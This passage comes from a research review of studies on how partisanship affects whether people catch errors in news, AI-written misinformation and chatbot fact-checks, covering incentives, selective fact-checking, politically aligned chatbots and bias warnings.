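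Yu and Opfer reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 1,000 people recruited online. They found motivated numeracy when they classified people by what those people had expected the data to show, but not when they classified them by political identity. The effect appeared for the skin cream as well as for gun control, which suggests that numerate people defend their expectations in general. That would favour the prior-knowledge explanation, but participants were right only 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. They also read the skin-cream data correctly more often when it contradicted their expectations (61%) than when it confirmed them (37%), which none of the three explanations predicts. The analysis was also unplanned, so it needs repeating.

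Experiments with headlines, however, weakly support Kahan's view. In the pooled American data, congruence moved the threshold further for people who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test. The interaction was 0.16 (interval 0.09 to 0.24), about half the size of the average congruence effect. Sultan and colleagues recommend caution because the interaction is small and larger, more representative studies have not found a similar one.

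Even if the effect is real, analytical thinkers catch more errors. The pooled estimates imply that a person half a unit above average on the model's scale of analytical thinking rejects about 76% of false congruent headlines and 86% of false incongruent ones. A person half a unit below average rejects about 60% and 68%. The gap between the two kinds of headline is slightly wider for the more analytical person.

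The table and the headlines may also require different kinds of thought. Anyone who does the arithmetic can find what the table shows, whatever they believe about guns. A headline contains no such proof, so careful readers have to compare it with what they know, which brings in their prior beliefs. Checking a chatbot's calculation is like reading the table, while judging its account of yesterday's events is like judging a headline.

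### Paying for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to be accurate but no new facts. So if payment narrows the partisan gap, people already knew more than their unpaid answers showed, or could have worked it out.

Paying people for correct answers often narrows the gap between partisans. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation* describes a 2015 experiment that asked Democrats and Republicans how the economy had performed under past presidents. Both gave their own party's presidents too much credit, but an incentive worth about 17 cents per correct answer cut the difference between them by more than half. In research from the same year, John Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for admitting they didn't know, which narrowed the gap further. Some partisans apparently give the survey answer that favors their party even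 though they know they are guessing.

Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, distinguish "motivated responding", in which people understand unwelcome information but give the answer they prefer anyway, from "motivated learning", in which they take in less of the information to begin with. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood announced payment only after people had seen a table of data, so the offer could not affect how carefully they first read it. Chung and colleagues report that the offer reduced the bias of some partisans but not others. The distinction matters for AI because a rater who spots an error and still approves the answer has a different problem from one who never saw it.

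Paying people for correct answers does not remove the partisan gap in how they judge news. Charles Angelucci and colleagues analysed quizzes in which 10,094 people tried to tell true stories from false ones for $1 per correct answer. According to Nieman Lab, people were about 4% more likely to choose the true story if it favoured their party. This rose to 11% just before the 2020 presidential election, even after the researchers accounted for how old each story was. The increase fits the motivational explanation, since people's wishes grow stronger during a campaign, but campaigns also expose people to more of their own side's claims, which could also explain it. Everyone could earn the money, so the quizzes cannot show how large the gap would have been without payment.

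Larger payments may not help much. Marginal Revolution's *Do better incentives limit cognitive biases?* (2020) reports an experiment in which 1,236 students in Nairobi worked on non-political problems that often mislead people. The highest payment, worth more than a month's income, made the students spend 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The greatest gains came on problems where they had been relying on intuition. So extra attention helps people who answer hastily, but does little for those who don't know how to find the right answer.

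### Which claims people choose to check

A reader who doubts a chatbot can look the claim up, and the motivational explanation predicts that people will do this more often for claims they dislike. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, tested this with 662 Americans. Each judged 18 news items that Snopes had rated true or false. A third of the items favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans and the rest were neutral. About half of the participants could press a button up to nine times to reveal whether an item was true. Some participants in each group received a bonus of 20 cents for each correct judgment.

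The button raised accuracy from about 54% to 72%. The bonus changed neither accuracy nor the amount of checking, and a later bonus of $1 did no better. But participants were already using about seven of their nine checks, so they had little room to check more. In a different experiment that Nieman Lab describes, 3,999 people judged scientific claims on a mock social network, and only extra money for correct answers got them to use a search engine.

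Politics had a small and uneven effect on checking. Democrats' checking rate rose about 7 to 9 percentage points more than independents' when an item favoured Republicans instead of neither party. Republicans showed no comparable increase for items that favoured Democrats. Bodishtianu and colleagues describe this as a difference between the parties, but only around 60 Republicans had the button. Their estimated increase was 3 points, plus or minus about 13, so they may have been just as selective as the Democrats. Neither group checked items that favoured their own side significantly less than other items, so the evidence for selective checking is limited to Democrats' extra checking of items that favoured Republicans.

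Familiarity mattered more. People were about 22 points less likely to check an item they had already heard of, and they also checked less when they thought an item was easy to judge. In a follow-up about 16 months later, 111 participants judged nine of the original items again alongside nine new ones. Having seen an item before reduced checking by 15 points. Bodishtianu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people have limited attention and save their effort for what seems new. But participants were given the correct answers at the end of the first session, so some may have skipped the check because they remembered them.

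Selective checking would affect error detection differently from a shift in threshold. A person who looks up only unwelcome claims learns which of them are true, and so gets better at telling true from false among those claims, but still judges welcome claims by intuition. Experiments that don't let people look anything up, including most headline experiments, would not detect this effect, so they may understate the asymmetry among people who check AI answers with a search engine.

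### What the cause means for remedies

The evidence does not favour one explanation for every case, so a remedy that works in one setting may fail in another. Paying people for accuracy should help when they are careless or when they give answers out of political loyalty that they don't quite believe. It should do little for a checker who sincerely expects the wrong answer to be right and has no way to find out otherwise. It also requires an answer key. Without one, an employer might reward raters for agreeing with the majority, and if most raters share the same politics, this would pay them to keep missing errors in answers that suit their politics.

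Reminders are a suitable remedy for inattention, but their wording matters. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with two instructions. Asking students to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no difference. It helped to tell them to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The first instruction probably failed because the students already thought they were being fair. A person checking a chatbot's deficit figure could likewise ask whether they would judge it the same way if it made the other party look bad.

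Better information should correct mistaken expectations if readers can use it easily. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people in Britain a table of invented data on whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. The table had the same trap as the gun-control one, and people read it more accurately when the correct answer suited their ideology. In the first experiment, 974 participants then saw the table again with a worked explanation of how to calculate the percentages, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the table itself included the percentages, and the bias fell substantially. The worked explanation had also included them, so anyone who read it through had the answer. This suggests people fall back on their beliefs when the evidence takes effort to use.

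Making a task easier doesn't always reduce bias. Yu and Opfer also showed their data as shaded lines instead of a table, which raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, but the improvement was no larger for gun control than for skin cream. Gustafsson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which simpler numbers made everyone more accurate but left most of the bias in place. An AI system that shows its source and calculation beside each claim would probably help people catch more errors, though they might still miss more of the errors that fit their politics than of those that don't.

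Politically mixed panels could help if the cause is motivation or prior knowledge, because an error that one member welcomes or expects may look suspicious to another. They would help less if the cause is inattention, because a Democrat and a Republican who are both skimming can miss the same wrong figure.

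## AI-written claims that favour or oppose the reader's politics

People wrote the headlines and political statements in the experiments described so far. AI-written falsehoods could be harder to catch because chatbots write fluently on any subject, or easier to catch if readers notice something odd about the style. Readers might also rely on their politics to a different degree when judging AI-written claims.

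### A laboratory test in Rome

Riccardo Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, tested this at LUISS, a university in Rome. His 76 participants each judged 30 short news items as true or false. Each item had a headline and a brief summary but named no outlet. Three answers are missing, leaving 2,277 decisions. Participants received €3 for taking part, plus €5 for each correct answer among three items drawn at random, one from each phase of the experiment. A correct answer was therefore worth 50 cents on average.

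In the first phase, the false items were claims that had circulated in public until someone debunked them. In the second, ChatGPT wrote them, but Manghi did not tell the participants. He gave ChatGPT a topic and a side, and asked for a false story supporting that side. ChatGPT also wrote the false items in the third phase, but each item, true or false, appeared with an estimate from Grok, xAI's chatbot, of the probability that it was true. Participants knew only that an AI had made the estimates, not which one or how accurate it was. In every phase, each participant saw seven true items and three false ones, drawn from a pool of ten true and six false.

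Before the task, participants rated their position on four issues from 0 to 10: immigration, economic policy, the EU and NATO, and LGBT rights. Manghi converted each answer to a position between −1 (the most progressive) and +1 (the most conservative) by subtracting 5 and dividing by 5. He gave each news item a direction, −1 or +1, according to the side it would support if true. Congruence is the participant's position multiplied by the item's direction.

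For example, a participant who answers 8 on immigration, and so wants tighter limits, has a position of (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. A story about excessive migration has a direction of +1, so its congruence for this participant is 0.6. For a story that supports more open borders, the congruence is −0.6. The score depends on people's views of the issue, not their party, so left-wing and right-wing voters who give the same answer get the same score.

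Manghi used a second score, *congruence bias*, to cover both misses and false alarms. It equals the congruence for a false item and minus the congruence for a true one, so it is positive whenever a participant's politics favour the wrong answer. For the participant in the example, it is 0.6 if the story about excessive migration is false and −0.6 if the story is true.

### Errors in the three phases

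Manghi reports each type of error as a share of all decisions. Dividing those figures by the shares of false and true items, respectively, gives the miss and false-alarm rates in this table, which are then used to calculate d′ and c.

| | Human-written false items | AI-written false items | AI-written false items, with AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| False items accepted (misses) | 29% | 26% | 25% |
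| True items rejected (false alarms) | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| d′ | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.61 |
| c | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Extra errors per unit of congruence bias | 6.3 points | 1.3 points | 15.2 points |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between any two phases. AI-written falsehoods were no harder to catch than human-written ones, and the AI's score did not help people overall. The lower c in the third phase means participants rejected items a little more readily. Most of the extra rejections were of true items, and the evidence for the increase is borderline (p = 0.055 for false alarms, second phase to third).

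Participants' politics did affect their errors. Across all three phases, each unit of congruence bias raised the chance of an error by 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. The two immigration stories in the example differ by 1.2 units of congruence, so if both were false, the participant would be about 9 percentage points more likely to accept the one that supported their view. This is close to the ten-point gap implied by the pooled American headline experiments, even though Manghi paid participants for correct answers. The experiment doesn't show whether motivation, prior knowledge or inattention caused the effect.

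Manghi concludes that people accepted false items that favoured their politics and rejected true items that opposed their politics. The evidence for the first error is weaker than the overall result suggests. The 7.8-point estimate combines both errors, and 70% of the items were true, so it depends more on people rejecting true items than on people accepting false ones. Each phase also had only 228 judgments of false items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap in how often people accept the two kinds of false item, an experiment would need roughly 300 judgments of each kind.

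The effect of politics nearly disappeared when ChatGPT wrote the false items, although the drop from the first phase could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The effect was strongest when participants saw the AI's score, at 8.9 points above the first phase (95% interval 1.6 to 16.6). With the score shown, the gap between the two immigration stories would be about 18 points. Manghi suggests that seeing an AI assess the news made participants warier, mainly of claims they disliked.

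### Whether the AI's score caused the change

Other differences between the phases could explain the increase. All participants went through the phases in the same order, because showing the AI's score earlier would have revealed that the experiment involved AI. By the third phase they had judged 20 items without feedback and may have been tired or bored. Manghi found that an item's position within a phase made no difference, but this can't rule out a change from one phase to the next.

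The phases also used different stories. Stories about LGBT rights, the issue on which participants' positions varied most, made up 18% of the first phase, 7% of the second and 36% of the third. The effect of politics was likewise smallest in the second phase and largest in the third. With only three phases, this could be a coincidence. But if people rely more on their politics when they judge stories about LGBT rights, the third phase would have shown a larger effect even without an AI score. Manghi's statistical controls account for some topics being harder than others, but not for politics mattering more on some topics, so they don't rule out this explanation.

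Another problem is that only 12 of the experiment's 48 stories were AI-written falsehoods. Manghi's margins of error account for differences between participants but not between stories, so a few unusual stories could have strongly affected the results.

In addition, ChatGPT wrote only false items, so participants who noticed its style could have used it to spot them. Stefkovics and Gere (2026) avoided this problem in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*. They showed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries eight headlines about the war in Ukraine. Two true and two false headlines were AI-generated, and the same number of each were human-generated. Participants did not know which headlines were AI-generated. They rated 47% of the AI-generated headlines and 44% of the human-generated ones as mostly or completely real, and the difference was similarly small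 across ideologies. Stefkovics and Gere did not score whether each headline suited the reader's politics, so their study cannot show whether AI authorship changes the political asymmetry. It does support Manghi's finding that AI authorship makes little difference to belief when readers are unaware of it.

### How participants used the AI's score

If participants had fully trusted the AI, they should have made fewer errors the more strongly its score pointed to the right answer, and if they had ignored it, the strength of the score should have made no difference. Manghi also considered that people might disregard only the scores close to 50%, which give little evidence either way, or might disregard those only when they went against the answer their politics favoured.

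The results did not match what full trust in the AI would predict. When the AI was ten points more confident in the correct answer, participants made only one percentage point fewer errors, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They made 26 points more errors on items with weak scores, between 35% and 65%. This increase fell to 16 points, with borderline significance, once Manghi accounted for the items' topics and other features. It was no larger when participants' politics favoured the wrong answer. He concludes that people disregarded weak scores whatever their politics. There was also a hint that strong, correct scores helped less when politics favoured the wrong answer, but it faded with the same controls.

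The extra errors may have come from the stories rather than the scores, because a story that Grok can't clearly rate as true or false is probably hard for people too. Everyone who judged one of these stories saw the same estimate from Grok, so there are no judgments made without it for comparison.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports a randomised experiment, which is better evidence because some participants judged the headlines without AI help. The language model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, people believed the headline more. An uncertain verdict can therefore cause people to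 miss false claims, perhaps because they take the uncertainty as a sign that a doubtful claim might be true.

An average can also hide differences between political groups. *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes two large online experiments in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both. Manghi had only 24 participants on the left and 21 on the right, too few to reliably detect such a difference. None of these fact-checks came from a chatbot with its own political leaning, which might change how people respond.

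### Chatbot answers that confirm or challenge the reader

Manghi's participants did not know that an AI had written some of the news they read. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, is closer to what happens when people knowingly ask a chatbot about politics. The researchers told ChatGPT to answer political questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter, as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican would, with either three citations or none. Participants saw screenshots of six answers, each on a different topic, and rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale. The main analysis covered 66 liberals and conservatives.

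Readers trusted the chatbot's competence 0.55 points more, and its morality 0.97 points more, when its answer confirmed their views than when it challenged them. The competence result is more relevant to error detection because it suggests that readers both disliked unwelcome answers and thought the chatbot was worse at its job. However, the questions were mostly about values and the researchers did not check whether the answers were factually accurate, so the study could not count the errors readers missed. It also can't separate the effect of agreeing with a claim from the effect of sharing its source's politics, since an answer written as a Republican would write it may make the chatbot itself seem Republican.

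Citations had no significant effect on trust, whether the answer confirmed or challenged the reader's views. The study had 66 participants, so this is weak evidence that citations make no difference. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations did increase trust in a commercial chatbot's answers, even when the citations were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. The participants who saw screenshots may have been unable to check them.

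The two studies' results may also differ because their topics did. The researchers who used the political questions suggest that citations help less when the answer depends on strongly held beliefs, or when readers don't value the cited source. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested whether the choice of source matters by showing 682 Americans partisan false news followed by an AI's verdict. When a false story favoured the reader's side, the correction worked better if the AI cited a source from that side. A Republican might therefore be more willing to give up a false deficit figure that flatters their party if the chatbot cites a conservative newspaper. But a citation that readers never open may only make a wrong answer look reliable.

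Moderate answers earned about as much trust as confirming ones, and scored 0.56 points higher than challenging answers on competence and 0.85 points higher on morality. Larger studies suggest that people are similarly tolerant of moderation. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected ratings of AI answers on 20 controversial issues from 7,434 Americans. On average, approval was less than 10% lower for answers with a paragraph for each side than for answers that took the rater's own side. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people rated politically neutral headlines as the most accurate, followed by those from their own side and then those from the other side. If both sides trust a balanced answer, both may miss the same error, so balance might reduce the asymmetry between them without making either side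 more careful.

People can also trust a chatbot less when it is more accurate. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports two experiments that used the same four versions of a chatbot. In one, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. In the other, the chatbot gave feedback on emails. On a separate test of factual questions, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the answers, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was right 82% of the time and the ordinary version 60%. Yet participants trusted the more accurate version less. Because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy outside the conversations, this doesn't show that participants rejected correct facts, but it does suggest that users can't be relied on to trust the more accurate of two assistants.

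### Errors planted in political answers

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that users may examine invented content less closely when it matches what they believe or want to be true. The evidence on headlines makes this plausible. However, no published experiment appears to have tested it directly by planting factual errors in chatbot answers that suit or oppose the reader's politics and counting how many errors each reader catches.

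Such an experiment could use three versions of one answer about the federal deficit. The correct version would give $1.99 trillion, and the false versions would give $1.77 trillion and $2.21 trillion. The errors are equally large, but the lower figure favours Republicans and the higher one favours Democrats. If the researchers assigned the versions at random within each party, differences in topic, length or style could not explain why Republicans missed one error more often than the other. Participants would need to mark any sentence they thought was wrong, without being told where to look. Marks on the correct figure would count as false alarms.

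## Chatbot fact-checkers from the user's own side and the other side

On the social network X, people can publicly ask a chatbot to check a political claim by tagging Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of those who asked Perplexity. Many users may therefore be checking claims with a chatbot they see as sharing their politics.

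A chatbot's fact-check can be wrong. Suppose a headline correctly reports that the deficit rose to $1.99 trillion, and a chatbot calls it false. People who accept that verdict miss the chatbot's error. A Republican would welcome the verdict and a Democrat would not, whichever side the chatbot seems to be on. People who distrust a chatbot from the other side might miss fewer of its errors, but they might also reject more of its correct verdicts.

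### One chatbot in two political versions

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, built two fact-checkers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and had instructions to express left-leaning principles, while the other had right-leaning sites and principles. Their answers began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and had to cite a fact-checking organisation such as Snopes where possible.

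The 705 American participants each saw eight recent political headlines, balanced between true and false and between the parties. They rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, discussed it with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot, and rated it again. In one study, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines. In the other, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The researchers never called the chatbots liberal or conservative, but they listed some of the outlets each one used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

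The left-leaning version labelled about nine in ten headlines correctly. The right-leaning version was slightly less accurate, correctly labelling 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. The table shows the average change in trust after each verdict.

| Headline and verdict | Both chatbots assigned | One chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, "True" (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
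| True headline, "False" (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, "False" (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, "True" (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot labelled headlines "False", people lost at least as much trust in true headlines as in false ones. People had trusted the true headlines more at the start, so that trust had further to fall, but there is no sign here that they recognised the mistaken verdicts. They were more resistant when the chatbot wrongly labelled headlines "True". Trust in false headlines then rose at most half as much as trust in true headlines did after a correct "True", even though it had more room to rise. Perhaps some of the false headlines remained implausible whatever the verdict.

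These averages do not show how many errors people missed, because a fall of one point could mean that everyone became a little more doubtful or that half the participants became much more so. No participants rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot, so the figures include any change caused by being asked again.

An "Unverifiable" verdict also lowered people's trust in false headlines, whereas an uncertain verdict in the earlier experiment made people believe them more. He and colleagues note that the earlier experiment used screenshots from a version of ChatGPT that had no web search and labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. Their own participants could ask follow-up questions and read the sources. When people can see that the chatbot has searched, they may take an uncertain verdict to mean that it found no support for the claim.

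### How much the chatbot's politics mattered

The researchers measured political distance on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. If a participant was slightly liberal and thought the chatbot was moderate, the distance was 1. They calculated each participant's distance from each headline in a similar way, using a separate group of 356 people who rated how good the headline would be for each party if it were true.

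For false headlines, distance from the chatbot made no significant difference. For true headlines in the study that assigned both chatbots, it mattered only in combination with distance from the headline. According to the model, each extra point of distance from the chatbot changed the rise in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline)

For a headline two points away, this is almost zero. For a headline four points away, it is about −0.11, so a chatbot four points from the user would raise trust by about 0.42 less than one that shared the user's politics exactly. An example is a liberal who asks a conservative chatbot about a true headline that helps Republicans.

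That calculation assumes a straight line, which fits the data only loosely. When He and colleagues divided the chatbots into close, middling and distant, the only significant difference was that distant chatbots raised trust in distant headlines less than middling chatbots did. Participants also rated the chatbots' politics after using them, so someone who disliked a verdict may have then decided that the chatbot was on the other side. That would produce the same pattern even if the chatbots' politics had influenced no one.

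Comparing the chatbots by their intended politics avoids this problem, and the difference is then very small. In random pairs of ratings, one for a chatbot on the user's own side and one for a chatbot on the other side, trust changed more favourably for the own-side chatbot only 11 percentage points more often than for the other.

Politics had a much clearer effect on which chatbot people chose. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning version, as did 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Those conservatives used the version that was wrong slightly more often.

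### Whether people resist an opposing chatbot's errors

In the main analysis, political distance from the chatbot had a small effect on trust, but this doesn't establish that people are equally bad at catching errors from either side's chatbot. The analysis has no term for the combination of a wrong verdict and the chatbot's politics, so its estimate of the effect of distance is the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

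This assumption could hide the effect. Suppose people discount whatever an opposing chatbot tells them about a true headline. They will end up trusting the headline less than other people do if the chatbot correctly says "True", but more if it wrongly says "False". A single estimate for both cases therefore mixes effects that point in opposite directions. Since most verdicts were correct, the estimate mainly reflects how people treat an opposing chatbot that is right.

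The study in which people chose their chatbot offers indirect evidence. Most of them picked one from their own side, so if people are less critical of such chatbots, wrong verdicts should have changed their trust more than the trust of people who had to use both. A wrong "False" did lower trust slightly more (1.02 points against 0.96), but a wrong "True" raised it less (0.27 against 0.45). The results are inconsistent, and there were few errors to study. The published significance tests imply roughly 400 wrong verdicts in 5,640 checks, only about 130 of them in the study that offered a choice.

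The chatbots also made their own mistakes, probably on headlines that were harder to check. An experiment could randomly assign wrong verdicts to the two chatbots and compare how often people believed the same error from each side.

### False headlines that suit the reader

One other result from He and colleagues is hard to interpret because their description conflicts with their estimate. In the study that offered a choice, they write that trust fell less for false headlines that matched the participant's politics, which would mean that corrections work worst on the falsehoods people like. But their estimate is +0.157 for each point of distance from the headline, which means that trust fell less for distant headlines and more for matching ones.

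The sentence may contain a mistake, or the two scales may run in opposite directions. Higher headline ratings meant a headline was better for Democrats. If higher numbers on the participants' scale meant they were more conservative, and nobody reversed one of the scales, then the variable called "distance" measures closeness. In that case, the sentence would be correct, but the finding about opposing chatbots and distant true headlines would apply to congruent ones instead.

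The formula as printed is probably right, because people presumably trusted false headlines that went against their politics less to begin with, so they had less trust to lose. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found an effect in the same direction for fact-checkers with declared politics, though they weren't AIs. The experiment showed 216 Americans Facebook-style posts, some with a warning from a "Blue Fact-Checker" or a "Red Fact-Checker". Warnings from both sides made false headlines seem less accurate, and they did so more when the headline suited the reader's politics. This doesn't mean that readers ended up less biased, since they may have started with much more belief in the headlines that suited them.

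Conservatives in that experiment responded especially well when the Blue Fact-Checker debunked a falsehood that helped liberals. They may have considered what the fact-checker stood to gain, since it had no obvious political reason to debunk a story that helped its own side.

### Warning people that ChatGPT opposes their party

Opposing politics mattered much more in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026). The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They each discussed one of these beliefs in a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up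 evidence.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants received no information about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems can't be perfectly neutral and that their makers try to reduce bias. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. The information about Altman was true, but Republicans saw only facts that tied him to Democrats, and Democrats saw only facts that tied him to Trump or showed him criticising their party.

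Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in ChatGPT's persuasive effect (95% interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% with the stronger partisan warning. The general statement about AI bias had no measurable effect, so people apparently resisted because the partisan warnings mentioned the other side.

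DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which person was more argumentative. People who had read the stronger warning resisted by writing more and challenging ChatGPT more, but there was little evidence that they were more dismissive. This resembles the motivated scrutiny that Taber and Lodge described.

Users normally find an AI system's mistakes by challenging it, but in this experiment ChatGPT was defending the consensus of economists. The warning therefore mostly led people to reject sound answers, which signal detection theory calls false alarms. It may also have helped people notice bad arguments, but the researchers did not plant any, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning made people better at telling good answers from bad ones or only more willing to reject answers.

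Some of the disagreement was about values rather than errors. One of the six beliefs was that the federal government should balance its budget in hard times, as a household must. Economists can explain why the comparison is misleading, but how much a government should borrow is partly a question of values. The result is clearer for beliefs such as tax cuts paying for themselves, where data could in principle show whether they are true.

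If the warning is credible, it is reasonable for people to be somewhat less persuaded. In the earlier example, the chatbot's claim that the deficit had stopped growing raised the Democrat's confidence from 20% to 50%, assuming the chatbot would make that claim 20% of the time if it were false. If a warning convinces the Democrat that the chatbot would make the false claim 30% of the time, their confidence rises only to 40%. The increase is then 20 points instead of 30, a third smaller, without any motivated reasoning.

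But someone who reasoned this way should also find the chatbot more convincing than usual when it argues against its supposed bias. For example, a Republican who supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left should give its case against rent control extra weight, since the left is more likely to favour the policy. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's party. Participants seem to have discounted all of ChatGPT's answers without considering which ones the alleged bias would affect.

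The size of the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider ChatGPT biased against them, but the partisan warnings raised this suspicion in both parties and largely closed the gap.

### Prior beliefs when the fact-checker is neutral

People can also resist an AI correction without suspecting that the system favours the other side. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed participants a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. They told participants that a non-partisan group had funded an automated fact-checker, which replied that gun ownership had not changed. The researchers then measured how far participants still believed the claim.

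A seven-point measure of stance combined each person's attitude to gun control with their place on the liberal–conservative scale. In a first study of 302 people, belief in the claim after the correction, also on a seven-point scale, was 0.29 points higher for each point towards the liberal, pro-gun-control end. These participants had expected such a system to be right about 70% of the time, though individual estimates ranged from 0% to 100%.

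In a second study, 1,072 people read how accurate the system supposedly was. Belief in the false claim was 0.43 points higher for each point of stance on gun control among those who read that it was 67% accurate, and 0.28 points higher among those who read that it was 97% accurate. For two people four points apart in stance, the gap in belief would therefore be about 1.7 points at 67% stated accuracy and 1.1 at 97%. People also believed the claim less on average when the stated accuracy was higher.

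Much of the remaining gap probably existed before the correction. Neither study had a group that saw the claim without a correction, but the researchers report data from about 1,500 people in their earlier studies who saw none. Among those people, the correlation between attitudes to gun control and belief was 0.44. In the second study, it was 0.34 with the less accurate system and 0.23 with the more accurate one. This suggests that the corrections reduced the influence of prior beliefs without eliminating it, although the comparison is between different samples.

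People's views of the fact-checker itself also differed by politics. In the first study, before anyone had seen the correction, liberals and supporters of gun control expected it to be slightly more accurate than others did. In the second, after it had rejected a claim that suited them, they rated it as less reliable. The effect was stronger when people had read that the fact-checker was 67% accurate. Amaddio and colleagues point out that this may be bias, but that people may also just be revising their opinion of an unfamiliar system because they know more about gun control than about the system.

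A chatbot fact-checker can be wrong, so a careful user would check the verdicts they like as well as the ones they dislike. If people mainly remember that it can be wrong when they dislike its answer, they will catch some of the errors that go against their politics and keep missing the ones that suit their politics. The studies don't show how much this happens, because they tested only one claim and the fact-checker was always right. That claim favoured gun control, so the studies also don't show whether conservatives would resist to the same extent when a false claim on their own side is corrected.

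### Progressives, conservatives and the AI label

In two experiments described by the University of Colorado Boulder, AI fact-checks outperformed human ones mainly among progressives. AI labels may still have helped conservatives as much as human labels did, so the result doesn't show that AI corrections don't work on conservatives.

The 370 participants, from the United States and Britain, saw posts on topics such as vaccines and immigration, with an AI fact-check, a human fact-check or no fact-check. The researchers also varied the reputation of the source. Conservatives relied more on that reputation. Shan (2024) reports in *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking* that, among progressives, a reputable poster could increase the advantage of AI fact-checkers over human ones. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, suggests that conservatives trust people because people are familiar and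 predictable, whereas progressives may trust the technology.

A more recent experiment found the opposite among Republicans. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, recruited 1,450 Republicans to use a simulated social network where invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced engagement with the false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Before collecting the data, Hegemann had predicted that AI labels would be less effective.

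The timing may explain part of the conflict. The American and British experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, while Hegemann collected data in September 2025. By then Republicans had also heard years of criticism of professional fact-checkers, and she suggests that they may see AI as less biased. The outcomes also differ, because Hegemann measured whether people reacted to a post, shared it or commented on it, and people can ignore a post they believe or comment on one they don't. The effects were also small, with labels of all kinds together reducing engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

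Some evidence supports the idea that people see an AI label as neutral. The Institute for PR summarises an experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues in which 645 Americans read a false post about one of the parties and then a correction. People found a correction less credible when it refuted a criticism of the party they opposed. This bias was significantly smaller when the correction carried an AI label than when it came from human experts, even though people trusted the experts most overall. An AI label may therefore reduce this bias, but only as long as people think the AI is politically neutral.

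### Why the results differ

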